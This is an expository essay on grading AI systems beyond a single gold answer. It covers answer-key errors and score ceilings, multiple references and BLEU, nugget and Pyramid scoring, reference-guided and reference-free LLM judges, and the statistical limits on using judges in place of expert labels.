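# Rubrics, multiple references, reference-free judging and execution checks as alternatives to a single gold answer

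## One gold answer and the limit it puts on scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers compare AI systems. Many benchmarks come with an answer key that gives one answer per question, called the gold answer, which the benchmark treats as correct. A grader compares each of a system's replies with the gold answer, and the score is the share that match. This method takes little effort, is repeatable, and works well while the people who wrote the key are clearly more reliable than the systems being tested. Once the systems are about as reliable as the key, a mismatch may mean that either the system or the key is wrong, and the score is the same in both cases. Researchers have developed several alternatives to the single gold answer. The main question about each is whether it removes this limit or replaces it with one set by the reliability of the people and models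 who write the new standard.

Word sense disambiguation is the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. One test item, for example, asks for the sense of "study" in "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth". The gold answer was the activity, a detailed critical inspection. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) gave the item to three professional lexicographers. All three independently chose the written document, because the next sentence mentions "the report". Under the old key, a system that chose the same sense as the lexicographers was marked wrong.

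For a multiple-choice item like this one, the grader only has to compare the chosen options. For a short written answer, a program can require the same string of characters (exact match), or a language model, called the judge, can decide whether two differently worded answers agree. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) gives the judge the question, the system's answer and a reference, and the judge returns true or false. A reference is any answer that a grader uses as a standard of comparison, and a gold answer is a single reference that the grader takes as final. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 very hard questions from experts in many fields, makes this explicit by telling the judge to compare the two answers and not to argue for any other.

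### Three faults of a gold answer

A gold answer can be wrong. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, describe a question that a system must turn into a database query. It asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12, but the gold query ranks schools by enrollment from kindergarten through grade 12 instead. The benchmark also supplies a hint that treats the two counts as the same, so a system that follows the hint reproduces the mistake, and one that correctly excludes kindergarten may be marked wrong.

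The gold answer can also be one of several right answers, in which case the grader wrongly rejects the others. For example, a medical question may ask which drug to start with when either of two would do. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), a statistical search for bad labels in seven benchmarks, found items for which no single gold answer is defensible.

The last fault is that the gold answer may be acceptable but mediocre, which happens mostly with longer answers such as summaries, explanations and translations. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an answer shares with the reference, so a better summary that leads with a point the reference missed will score lower. A judge that returns only true or false has a milder version of this problem, because it gives an answer much better than the reference the same "true" as a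 copy of it. Such a grader has little headroom, the ability to distinguish between systems better than those that existed when it was written.

### The ceiling

The effect of the first two faults is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share e of the gold answers is wrong. A flawless system gives the correct answer to those questions and loses every one of them. Suppose also that on a share v of the remaining questions the system gives a valid answer which the grader rejects because the key holds a different valid one. The highest score that the flawless system can get, the single-reference ceiling, is

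(1 − e)(1 − v).

With e = 0.06 and v = 0.05, 94 questions in 100 have a sound key. The system loses 5% of those 94, so it scores about 89% without losing any points to its own mistakes.

The share e depends only on the key, whereas v depends partly on the system. A flawless system that shares the key writer's habits will pick the listed alternative more often than a flawless system that does not, so two perfect systems can have different ceilings. The formula leaves out the effect of mediocre references because it counts each answer as right or wrong and cannot represent one answer being better than another.

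The ceiling matters more as systems' scores get closer to it. At a score of 50%, a few bad gold answers in a hundred make little difference. In word sense disambiguation, the best published systems scored around 79–83% for years, and Philippov and colleagues point out that the systems' own errors then far outnumbered those in the gold answers. Above 90%, the two kinds of error are about equally common.

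### How the weaker system can win

Errors in an answer key can distort rankings when some systems make the same errors and others don't. If the errors lowered every system's score by the same amount, the rankings wouldn't change.

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's gold answers are wrong. System A is right 95% of the time, equally often on questions with correct and faulty gold answers. Its right answers earn points only on the 90% of questions where the gold answer is correct, so it scores about 0.95 × 90% = 85.5%, or up to half a point more if its mistakes on the other questions match the faulty gold answers. System B is right 88% of the time but repeats every faulty gold answer. It therefore gets credit for 88 of every 90 questions with correct gold answers and all 10 with faulty ones, which gives it a score of 98%. System A is 7 points more accurate than System B but scores about 12.5 points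 lower.

If A is right with frequency a and B with frequency b, A scores a(1 − e) and B scores b + e, so B leads whenever b is greater than a(1 − e) − e. With these numbers the threshold is 75.5%, so B could be wrong on nearly a quarter of the questions and still outscore A. B's score of 98% is also above the ceiling for this benchmark, which is 90% even if the grader never rejects a valid alternative. A score above the ceiling is a warning sign, because no system can reach it by answering correctly.

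No real system is likely to copy every error in a key, as B does, but one could easily copy some of them. It may have seen the key during training or learned from data that the same annotators labeled by the same conventions. Benchmark builders also reuse older datasets, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found that some benchmarks had copied bad labels unchanged from their source datasets.

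Philippov and colleagues found an actual reversal when they scored several systems' fixed predictions on 4,861 items against three successive versions of the answer key. The systems included SANDWiCH, a specialized system trained on the field's labeled corpora, and GPT-5.5, a general language model.

| Answer key | SANDWiCH | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| 2022 correction | 86.1% | 91.8% |
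| 2026 correction | 85.2% | 95.6% |

The last row needs some caution because the lexicographers reviewed only items whose labels were disputed by at least six of eight GPT-5.5 variants. Corrections could therefore fall only where GPT-5.5 already disagreed with the key. But the order had flipped by the 2022 correction, which predates GPT-5.5, and Claude Fable 5, released after the selection, gained 3.3 points from the last step, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5. So the reversal looks solid, though the exact size of the final gap looks uncertain.

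Some evidence also supports this mechanism. The same researchers used frontier models to relabel a standard training corpus, then retrained three older specialized systems on it without changing their design. The systems improved by several points on test sets that had not been relabeled. They had been learning the annotators' errors. SANDWiCH was not one of the three, so the explanation is still an inference for that system, though I would be surprised if the true one were very different.

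Correcting benchmark errors has also changed rankings in other fields. Jin and Zhu drew 100 questions at random from BIRD, a widely used database-query benchmark, corrected the errors by hand and reran all 16 open-source systems from its leaderboard. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first, and others moved by as many as nine places in either direction. Some of the gain comes from rewording unclear questions, and with only 100 questions, small differences in rank mean little. *RePOPE* (2025) relabeled a benchmark about which objects appear in an image, and some of the top-scoring models dropped to the bottom.

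The effect does not always occur, though. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports an audit of a medical answer key. Removing all 125 suspect questions raised the score of each of twelve models by two to three points and did not change their order, except for two DeepSeek models that had been tied.

### What audits of answer keys have found

The medical audit separated the answer key's faults by type. The auditor, a language model (Claude Opus 5.5), reviewed 612 questions, including 445 on which the four leading models disagreed and, as a check, 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve models had answered correctly. It chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, re-examined all 136 objections, and 125 survived. Of the 60 surviving objections on the 445 disputed questions, 4 concerned a wrong answer, 2 an outdated answer, 15 an equally defensible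 alternative, and 39 an ambiguous or flawed question. At least on this key, outright error was the smaller part of the problem. Clinicians have yet to review the flagged questions.

Humanity's Last Exam has attracted more auditors than most benchmarks, and their figures differ considerably. Phan and colleagues, who created the benchmark, estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of its answers. In biology, chemistry and health, the figure was 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as disputed. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes a post by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research, which estimated that 29% (plus or minus 3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions have answers that conflict with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam"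 chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis, while the benchmark's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough of these audits. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation separately, several frontier models attempted each question repeatedly, and a second group of experts weighed both kinds of evidence. They passed 668 of the 2,500 items unchanged. For items that looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and a final panel settled on one version, which produced 1,143 revised items. Another 689 remained uncertain. Some revisions fixed badly worded questions, so the 46% of items revised is not the rate of wrong gold answers. The change in scores is a better measure of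 how much the faults mattered. Eight models gained 7 to 10 points on average on the new version, and 30 to 40 points on the items where the question or answer had been faulty.

Benchmark quality varies widely by field. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI auditor to check 168 benchmarks and found major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks, including unclear instructions and broken software environments as well as wrong answer keys. The rate was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and highest in safety and alignment (42.2%), followed by medicine (41.5%). Even math benchmarks written by experts can contain many errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's research-level problems, but in June 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) addressed errors in 42% of them.

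This work has two common weaknesses. First, many auditors find suspect items by looking for places where strong models disagree with the key. This is efficient, but it tends to miss errors that the models and the key share, which are the errors that would help a System B. Second, corrections can also be wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) compared its own relabeling of 100 mathematics questions with an earlier one by human experts. The two agreed on all but one question, where an expert had replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one.

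### Specification error and verdict error

Grading can fail through a specification error or a verdict error. In a specification error, the standard requires the wrong things or omits the right ones, as when the gold answer is wrong or valid alternatives are missing. In a verdict error, the standard is sound but the grader misapplies it. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* gives an example in which the correct answer is "$4.00" but the grading program accepts only "4".

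Such verdict errors can be large. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models on 15 tasks and compared rule-based text matching with the verdicts of a language model that had the same reference answers. Human annotators agreed with that model's verdicts 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, text matching lowered Qwen-3 32B's score by almost 24 points and its ranking by about 18 places, while Gemma-3 27B lost nothing. Almost all of Qwen's loss arose after the program had extracted an answer, when it compared that answer with the key.

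Verdict errors and specification errors need different remedies. A better judge can recover Qwen's 24 points, but it cannot correct a wrong key, and a judge that follows its instructions perfectly will always enforce that key. The instruction in Humanity's Last Exam not to argue for another answer guards against verdict errors, but it also makes the judge enforce wrong keys. The ceiling formula covers only specification errors. If the grader also rejects 2% of the answers that match the key, the 89% ceiling falls to about 87.5%.

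Each alternative to a single gold answer shifts these two errors differently. With several references, the grader accepts a match with any of them, which should lower v but does not correct a wrong reference. In reference-free judging, the judge sees only the task and the answer, so its own knowledge and taste become the standard. A rubric replaces the model answer with a list of criteria for the task, usually weighted, which the judge marks one by one as met or not met, so whoever writes it must think of everything a good answer could contain. Execution-based checking runs the output, for instance against software tests or in a program that verifies mathematical proofs. This leaves little room for verdict error, but the tests can still demand the wrong things. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) flags 23% of the tasks in one leading coding benchmark because their tests would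 reject some correct solutions.

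## Several reference answers instead of one

When an answer key lists only one of several valid answers, the obvious fix is to add more. Machine translation researchers did this early because two competent translators seldom produce the same sentence, so grading against a single translation would penalize many good ones.

### Counting shared phrases

*BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) assumes that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. It measures closeness to several human translations at once by calculating what share of the candidate's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) appear in at least one of them. One example is a Chinese sentence about the army obeying the Party, with three human reference translations. In a good candidate, 17 of the 18 words appear in at least one reference (the exception is "obeys"), but only 12 appear in the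 first reference. In a poor candidate, only 8 of the 14 words appear in any of the three.

Simple counting is easy to fool. A candidate that consists of "the" seven times gets a perfect score, since every word occurs in a reference. The program therefore caps the credit for each word at the most times it occurs in any one reference, which cuts the score from 7/7 to 2/7. A two-word candidate, "of the", would still get full marks, so the final formula also penalizes short output:

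BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the capped share of matching n-grams. BP depends on the candidate's length c and the reference length r. It is 1 if c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. For each sentence, the program uses the reference closest in length to the candidate, and it adds up the lengths over the whole test set.

BLEU does not reward a candidate for covering more of the references' words, because the references are alternatives and a good answer needs only one of them. If the references are "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", then "I always invariably perpetually do" covers every word but is a worse translation than any of them. BLEU still gives some credit to such mixtures, though, because it counts matches from different references within one sentence.

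On about 500 sentences, a human translator scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two, for the same translations. Scores based on different numbers of references are therefore not comparable. Four references also still miss much valid variety, since a competent human got only about a third of the maximum score. This did little harm in 2002, when the best of three commercial systems scored 0.0930 against two references. Papineni and colleagues found that the three systems and two human translators ranked in the same order when they used one randomly chosen reference per story. They concluded that one reference per sentence might be enough for a large test set if the references did not all come from the same translator. They expected differences in style to cancel out because every system is compared with the same references. As with answer keys, the differences don't cancel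 out if one system shares the reference writers' habits.

### From several summaries to a list of facts

Shared phrases are a poorer guide for summaries, because writers also disagree about what to include. In the Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004, annotators mark the separate facts in several human summaries and weight each fact by the number of summaries that contain it. A good summary should include the facts with higher weights before those with lower weights. Lin and Demner-Fushman explain in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?* (2006) that the method equates a fact's importance with its popularity. With four reference summaries, an important fact that only one writer included counts a quarter as much as a fact that all four included, and an important fact that they all missed doesn't count at all.

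TREC, a series of shared evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took a similar approach to questions such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?". *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes the pilot, which had 25 questions and eight sets of system responses. For each question, an assessor read the question author's definition and all the responses, then listed the "nuggets", meaning facts that a response either clearly contains or clearly doesn't. The assessor then marked some nuggets as vital. For Reeve, his acting career, accident and treatment were vital, while his activism and autobiography were optional.

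One response mentioned the acting, the accident and the activism. Two of these were among the three vital facts on the list, so its recall was two thirds. A response was also allowed 100 characters for each listed fact it contained, and it lost points if it ran longer. The optional fact counted toward this allowance but not toward recall. Voorhees used length because assessors found it unworkable to count every fact in a response, listed or not. When a second assessor repeated the whole exercise, only two systems with nearly equal scores swapped places in the ranking.

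A nugget list resembles a rubric, since a grader checks its items one by one and some count more than others. The main difference is that the items come from existing answers. This gives it an advantage over a fixed set of references, because it can include facts from a system's answer that the question's author never thought of. Systems evaluated after the list is finished can't add facts to it.

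Lin and Demner-Fushman found that the split between vital and optional facts made the scores fragile. A response with no vital fact scored zero whatever else it contained, and for a question about the F16 fighter, the only vital fact was that the first ones were built in 1974. In 2004, the median score was zero on 41 of 64 questions. To fix this, they borrowed the Pyramid idea. They had nine more assessors sort the existing facts into vital and optional, then weighted each fact by how many of the ten assessors called it vital.

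The new weights ranked systems more like the individual assessors did. The average rank correlation was 0.93–0.94, where 1 means an identical order, compared with 0.88–0.92 between the official ranking and each new assessor's. This comparison slightly favors the new weights, because each assessor was one of the ten whose votes set them. Adding a second assessor clearly improved agreement, but further assessors brought no statistically significant gain. The nine new assessors could only reweight a list of facts that one person had written, and couldn't add missing ones.

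Language models now do much of this work. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) describes AutoNuggetizer, which uses a model to write the nuggets and check answers for them. The paper compares the results with those of NIST assessors. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) reports that the models appear stricter than the assessors about whether an answer contains a nugget. Having assessors start from model-drafted nugget lists did not noticeably bring their judgments closer to the models'.

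### What extra references buy

Suppose that a grader accepts any answer that matches at least one of k references. If each reference independently covers a given valid answer with probability p, the chance that at least one covers it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If each is wrong with probability w, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − w)^k. With p = 0.5 and w = 0.05:

| References | Valid answer covered | At least one reference wrong |
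|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 75% | 10% |
| 4 | 94% | 19% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 34% |

The last column overstates the problem for a flawless system, which can still match one of the other three references if one of four is wrong. However, a weaker system that gives the wrong answer in that reference also gets credit. Extra references raise the highest score a system can achieve, but they also cause more wrong answers to be marked correct.

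A grader could instead require a match with most of the references. With three references, two or more are wrong only 0.7% of the time. But this gives up the gain in coverage. A valid answer that each reference covers with probability 0.5 matches at least two of the three half the time, the same as with one reference. For a less common answer, with p = 0.3, coverage falls from 30% with one reference to 22%, whereas accepting any match would raise it to 66%.

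All these figures assume that the references are independent, which they rarely are, because experts in a field read the same textbooks and language models learn from much the same text. Suppose a fifth of the valid answers are unknown to every available writer, and each reference covers any given one of the rest with probability 0.625. One reference still covers 50% of the valid answers overall, but four cover 78% instead of 94%, and adding more can never raise coverage above 80%.

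Adding references doesn't help with mistakes they all share. If four references are each wrong on 5 questions in 100 and their errors are independent, all four are wrong on about 6 questions in a million. If they all make the same mistakes, all four are wrong on 5 questions in 100, and a flawless system is marked wrong on those questions, as it would be with a single gold answer.

### References for a language-model judge

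*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) tested what references add when the grader is a language model. Eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters judged which of two answers was better. A judge's accuracy is how often it agreed with the choice human annotators had already made, and guessing gives 50%. The 1,385 pairs came from five datasets on instruction-following, chat and summarization, and each judge saw every pair twice, once in each order. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the eleven, wrote the references.

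| Source of the prompt | No reference | One GPT-4o reference |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 72.3% | 74.0% |
| HREF | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| Shi and colleagues | 73.7% | 79.1% |

The headline gain of 6.8 points is the difference between the best and worst figures, so part of it comes from a better prompt. With the new prompts, adding the reference accounts for a gain of 5.4 points. With the two older prompts, which give the judge little guidance on using the reference, adding it gains about 2 points. The new prompt, RefEval, instructs the judge to check facts against the reference and to compare how closely each answer matches it.

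References helped weak judges most. Mistral-7B scored 8 points higher with references than with the new reference-free prompt, and Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.3 points higher, while Qwen-2.5-14B scored almost a point lower. GPT-4o gained 0.8 points using references it had written itself. The most likely explanation is that a reference gives a weak judge knowledge it lacks, so references should help less as the judge's ability approaches that of the reference's writer.

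Tests with references from weaker models fit that explanation fairly well. On four of the datasets, the judge Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.2% with no reference and 85.6% with one from GPT-4o. With a reference from Tulu-2-7B, a much smaller model than the judge, it scored 83.4%, a gain of only 0.2 points. Qwen-2.5-7B, a much weaker judge, gained about 2 points from Tulu-2-7B's references.

Shi and colleagues then added references from four more models: two versions of Claude, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In the voting design, the judge compares the two answers several times, with a different reference each time, and the majority verdict is final. Accuracy was 81.4% with the best single reference, 81.8% with two (a simulated figure), 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. The first reference adds about 5 points, and the next four together add less than 1. Correlated references would produce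 this pattern, but so would judges that had reached the limit of their ability.

The other design puts three references into one prompt, and it was less accurate than RefEval with one reference, which scored 78.2% on the four datasets. Accuracy was 76.2% when the judge had to choose the answer more similar to the set as a whole. It was 74.8% when the judge had to choose the answer that best matched any one reference, the closest test here to the any-of-k rule. The wording explains some of the gap, since a single-reference prompt that also asked for the more similar answer, with reasoning first, reached only 76.5%.

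Scores fell most on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer looks attractive but departs from the instruction. The similarly worded single-reference prompt scored 73.3% on these pairs, while the two joint prompts scored 67–68%. Perhaps a plausible bad answer is more likely to resemble something in three references than in one, or perhaps small judges lose track of so much text. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

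Voting did not help on the adversarial pairs either (74.8%, against 74.9% with one reference), but better references did. An expert rewrote 23 of GPT-4o's references without seeing the answers under comparison, and four stronger judges gained 1.6 to 1.9 points. For GPT-4o, that is about 5 of the 319 pairs. This somewhat overstates the benefit because the 23 were cases that GPT-4o had misjudged, so its score on them had little room to fall.

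### Writing the reference from the answer

Anyone who writes a fixed set of references has to guess what valid answers will look like. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *RevisEval* by having a language model correct the answer under test and using the corrected version as the reference. They had noticed that references helped a GPT-4 judge more when the references were similar to the answers being judged.

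On a story test, well-written human references lowered the GPT-4 judge's rank correlation with human ratings from 0.24 with no reference to 0.18. Revised references, which are corrected versions of the system's own output, gave 0.25. One test item asks for an ending to a story that begins with a two-year-old eating an apple. In the human reference the child chokes at a party, while in the system's ending he drops some apples. Human raters gave the system's ending an average of 3.8. The judge gave it 1 with the human reference, 1 with no reference, and 3 with the revised reference. In translation, where the human references were already close to the candidates, they raised the correlation from 0.35 to 0.41, and revised references did about as well.

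Comparing two answers takes more care, because a reference made by revising one of them favors that one. When Zhang and colleagues asked the model to revise both into a single text, it produced illogical mixtures, so they had it revise one answer, chosen at random, with the other as guidance. Across three preference benchmarks, GPT-4's average accuracy was 74.9% with no reference, 76.4% with its own direct answer as the reference and 78.1% with a revised one. On one benchmark only, they also tried five revisions, each aimed at one quality such as accuracy or depth, and took a vote among them, which added another point.

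The RevisEval paper also compares its method with Div-Ref, which paraphrases a human reference ten times. With a GPT-4 judge, the paraphrases raised the correlation on summaries from 0.40 to 0.44, ahead of RevisEval's 0.41. On stories, they raised it only from 0.25 to 0.27, while RevisEval reached 0.35. The ten paraphrases vary a story's wording but keep its plot, so they are far from independent in the k-reference arithmetic.

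RevisEval depends on the reviser noticing what is wrong. In one example, the reviser corrected an answer that had converted 15°C to 77°F instead of 59°F. If the reviser misses an error, the error appears in both the answer and the reference, and the comparison counts it as agreement. On JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can spot factual and logical errors, revision raised GPT-4 Turbo's overall accuracy from 53% to 64% but lowered its accuracy on mathematics from 70% to 64%.

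### Credit for resemblance

Extra references work best when there are few valid answers and someone can list them. For example, if two drugs are equally good and the references include both, a grader credits either one.

With longer answers, the grader still rewards resemblance to a reference. RefEval instructs the judge to discourage content "beyond what is present in the Reference Output", so an answer that adds a correct and useful point can lose to one that leaves it out. References also raised the average agreement between pairs of judges from 77% to 81%. Higher agreement is welcome when the reference is good, but judges that rely on the same reference will also share its omissions.

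Shi and colleagues then used such judges to train two models. The advantage over reference-free judging was substantial for both models in coding and mathematics, but smaller for one of them in creative tasks, where good answers differ most.

None of this tests headroom very well. The answers in MT-Bench, one of the five datasets, come from GPT-4 and five other early models. High accuracy on those pairs is weak evidence of how a judge given a GPT-4o reference would treat an answer that GPT-4o could not have written.

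## Judging without a reference answer

In reference-free judging, the judge relies only on its own knowledge, and an answer gets no credit for resembling a reference. This seems to remove the limit that the quality of a reference places on scoring. A system that summarizes a report better than any human has can still get the higher mark, provided the judge recognizes that its summary is better.

In single-answer grading, a judge scores one answer, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it sees two systems' answers to the same question and picks the better one or calls a tie. A system's result is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Pairwise comparison can reveal small differences, but comparing 100 systems with each other takes 4,950 pairings per question. Single-answer grading takes far fewer judgments, but its scores may shift when the judge model changes.

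### MT-Bench and the misled judge

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested both methods on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. In one, the chatbot has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six chatbots answered the questions, GPT-4 judged the answers, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Agreement was nearly 100% for systems that were far apart but only about 70% for closely matched ones, whose ranking depends most on the judge.

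These figures measure agreement with human preferences, and people can prefer an answer that contains mistakes. One example in the paper asks how the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life. GPT-4 rated Vicuna-13B's answer above LLaMA-13B's and called it "relevant and accurate". Vicuna's answer was better, since LLaMA's was mostly repetition. But in Vicuna's first example, borrowing costs rise when the Fed buys bonds, while such purchases normally lower them.

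Zheng and colleagues also found that the order of the answers can change the verdict. Given pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 reached the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 24%. Their remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree. In another test, they padded 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of a list that each already contained. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each chose the padded version 21 times, and GPT-4 chose it twice.

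In their mathematics test, GPT-4 compared LLaMA-13B's and Vicuna-13B's answers to ten questions, with each pair shown in both orders. It accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of the 20 judgments, even on elementary problems it could solve on its own. Telling it to solve each problem before grading cut the failures to 6, but it often repeated mistakes from the answers it was grading. The failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 wrote its solution without seeing the answers and then received that solution as a reference.

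Many of the 14 failures were therefore verdict errors, since GPT-4 had the knowledge it needed but the answers in the prompt misled it. Twenty judgments by a model that is now several generations old are weak evidence of failure rates today. The third version is still useful because it supplies a reference without human work, but it depends on the judge's own solution being right.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

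Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested what happens when the judge's own solution is wrong. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each. One question is how a two-year telephone lease with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000 affects the accounts after nine months. Under a simplified accounting rule for small leases, the firm spreads the total evenly over the two years, so the expense is $7,875, although the firm has paid only $3,000 so far. Without this rule, a judge can't determine which figure is right from the answer alone.

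The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written their reference answers, 15 of which were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. After correcting these, the researchers collected 1,200 answers from six models and had human annotators mark each one three times. They set aside the 14% on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six models then served as judges. Because each had also answered the questions itself, the researchers could separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong. They measured agreement with the annotators by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance alone would produce. These are the results for three of the judges when they marked single answers as correct or incorrect:

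| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered wrongly. A human-written reference restored most of the agreement on these questions, so the main problem was probably missing knowledge, though the questions are presumably harder and their answers might be difficult to grade for other reasons too. Missing knowledge affected many verdicts, since even GPT-4o, the best of the six judges on the finance questions, answered only 68% of them correctly. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much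 smaller model, could judge better with human-written references than GPT-4o could without them.

In pairwise comparisons, the MT-Bench technique of giving the judge its own answer as a reference raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 where that answer was right and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 where it was wrong.

Krumdick and colleagues also varied the quality of the reference, using the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.69 with a human-written one and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answer. It fell to 0.21 when the researchers altered the human-written reference to make it wrong. Correctness therefore mattered more than who wrote the reference, and a wrong reference was worse than none. A rough weighted average of the kappas for the correct and altered human-written references suggests that nearly half the references would have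 to be wrong before it was better to use none. When given a wrong reference, the judges occasionally overruled it and graded the answer correctly, but more often they rejected correct answers.

### The judge as an unwritten answer key

A judge that approves only answers it would have given itself is in effect using its own beliefs as an unwritten answer key. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that such a judge can reverse a ranking.

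Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and gives credit to answers that match its own. System A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and System B gets them right plus 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, only wrong answers earn credit. A therefore scores 95, for the 80 questions and the 15 where both it and the judge are wrong. B scores 85, although it is 10 points more accurate than A. A flawless system would score 80, which is the judge's own accuracy.

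This worst case assumes that the better systems are right wherever the judge is, and that the judge marks answers by comparing their conclusions with its own, whereas a real judge may find a good explanation convincing. With more than two options, the judge and a system can also choose different wrong answers. Dorner and colleagues tested a more realistic case with Llama-3 70B, which was right on 79% of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects. They used its choices as the answer key for the ten highest-scoring models on a public leaderboard. The models' ranking changed considerably but did not fully reverse.

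### What expert labels can repair

One remedy is to have experts mark a small random sample and use it to correct the judge's score. Suppose a judge approves 92% of a system's 10,000 answers. On another 200 answers, the judge approves 91% and experts approve 86%. The judge's approval rate on this sample is 5 points too high, so the corrected score is 87%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The corrected score is right on average whatever the judge's bias, but the correction is noisy because it comes from only 200 answers.

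The saving depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the experts' from one answer to the next. If ρ is the correlation between the two sets of verdicts, then even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge, the number of expert labels needed for a given precision falls at best to

(1 − ρ²) × the number needed without the judge.

Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can beat this. Their main theorem is that if a judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the answers of the system it grades, then ρ² is at most one half. The judge can then save at most half of the expert labels.

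The reason is that such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are wrong answers. Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge is also right about 900 of the answers. At best, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 good ones, so half of its rejections are mistaken. Here ρ² is 0.44, and 560 expert labels are as useful as 1,000 would be without the judge. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 good ones, ρ² falls to 0.20 and the experts must label 800. A judge that approves every answer is also right 90% of the time, but it doesn't reduce the number of expert labels needed.

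The theorem assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that the experts' sample is random, and that the method ignores the content of individual questions. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the largest possible saving stayed below half except when leading models judged Llama-2-7B, a far weaker model. Letting the judge express degrees of confidence helped a little, but savings for frontier models still stayed below half.

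The theorem also assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the system, the number of expert labels needed can fall further, by a factor of up to 2/ε. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes, a quarter of the labels could be enough.

### Self-preference and shared habits

Judges may also favor answers they wrote themselves. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. Zheng and colleagues could not determine whether the judges had a self-preference bias, because they had little data and the judges also favored some other models. A controlled test is difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

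Krumdick and colleagues used marks from human annotators to count the judges' actual mistakes. On average, judges passed wrong answers more often when the answers were their own, and the gap was widest with no reference or with the judge's own answer as the reference. A model that gives $3,000 as the lease expense because it doesn't know the accounting rule will probably accept $3,000 as a judge for the same reason, so the gap could arise even if judges don't recognize a familiar style.

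Self-preference could particularly harm reference-free judging, whose main attraction is that it can reward answers better than a reference answer. A judge that overrates its own answers may reject a better one from a stronger system or a human expert.

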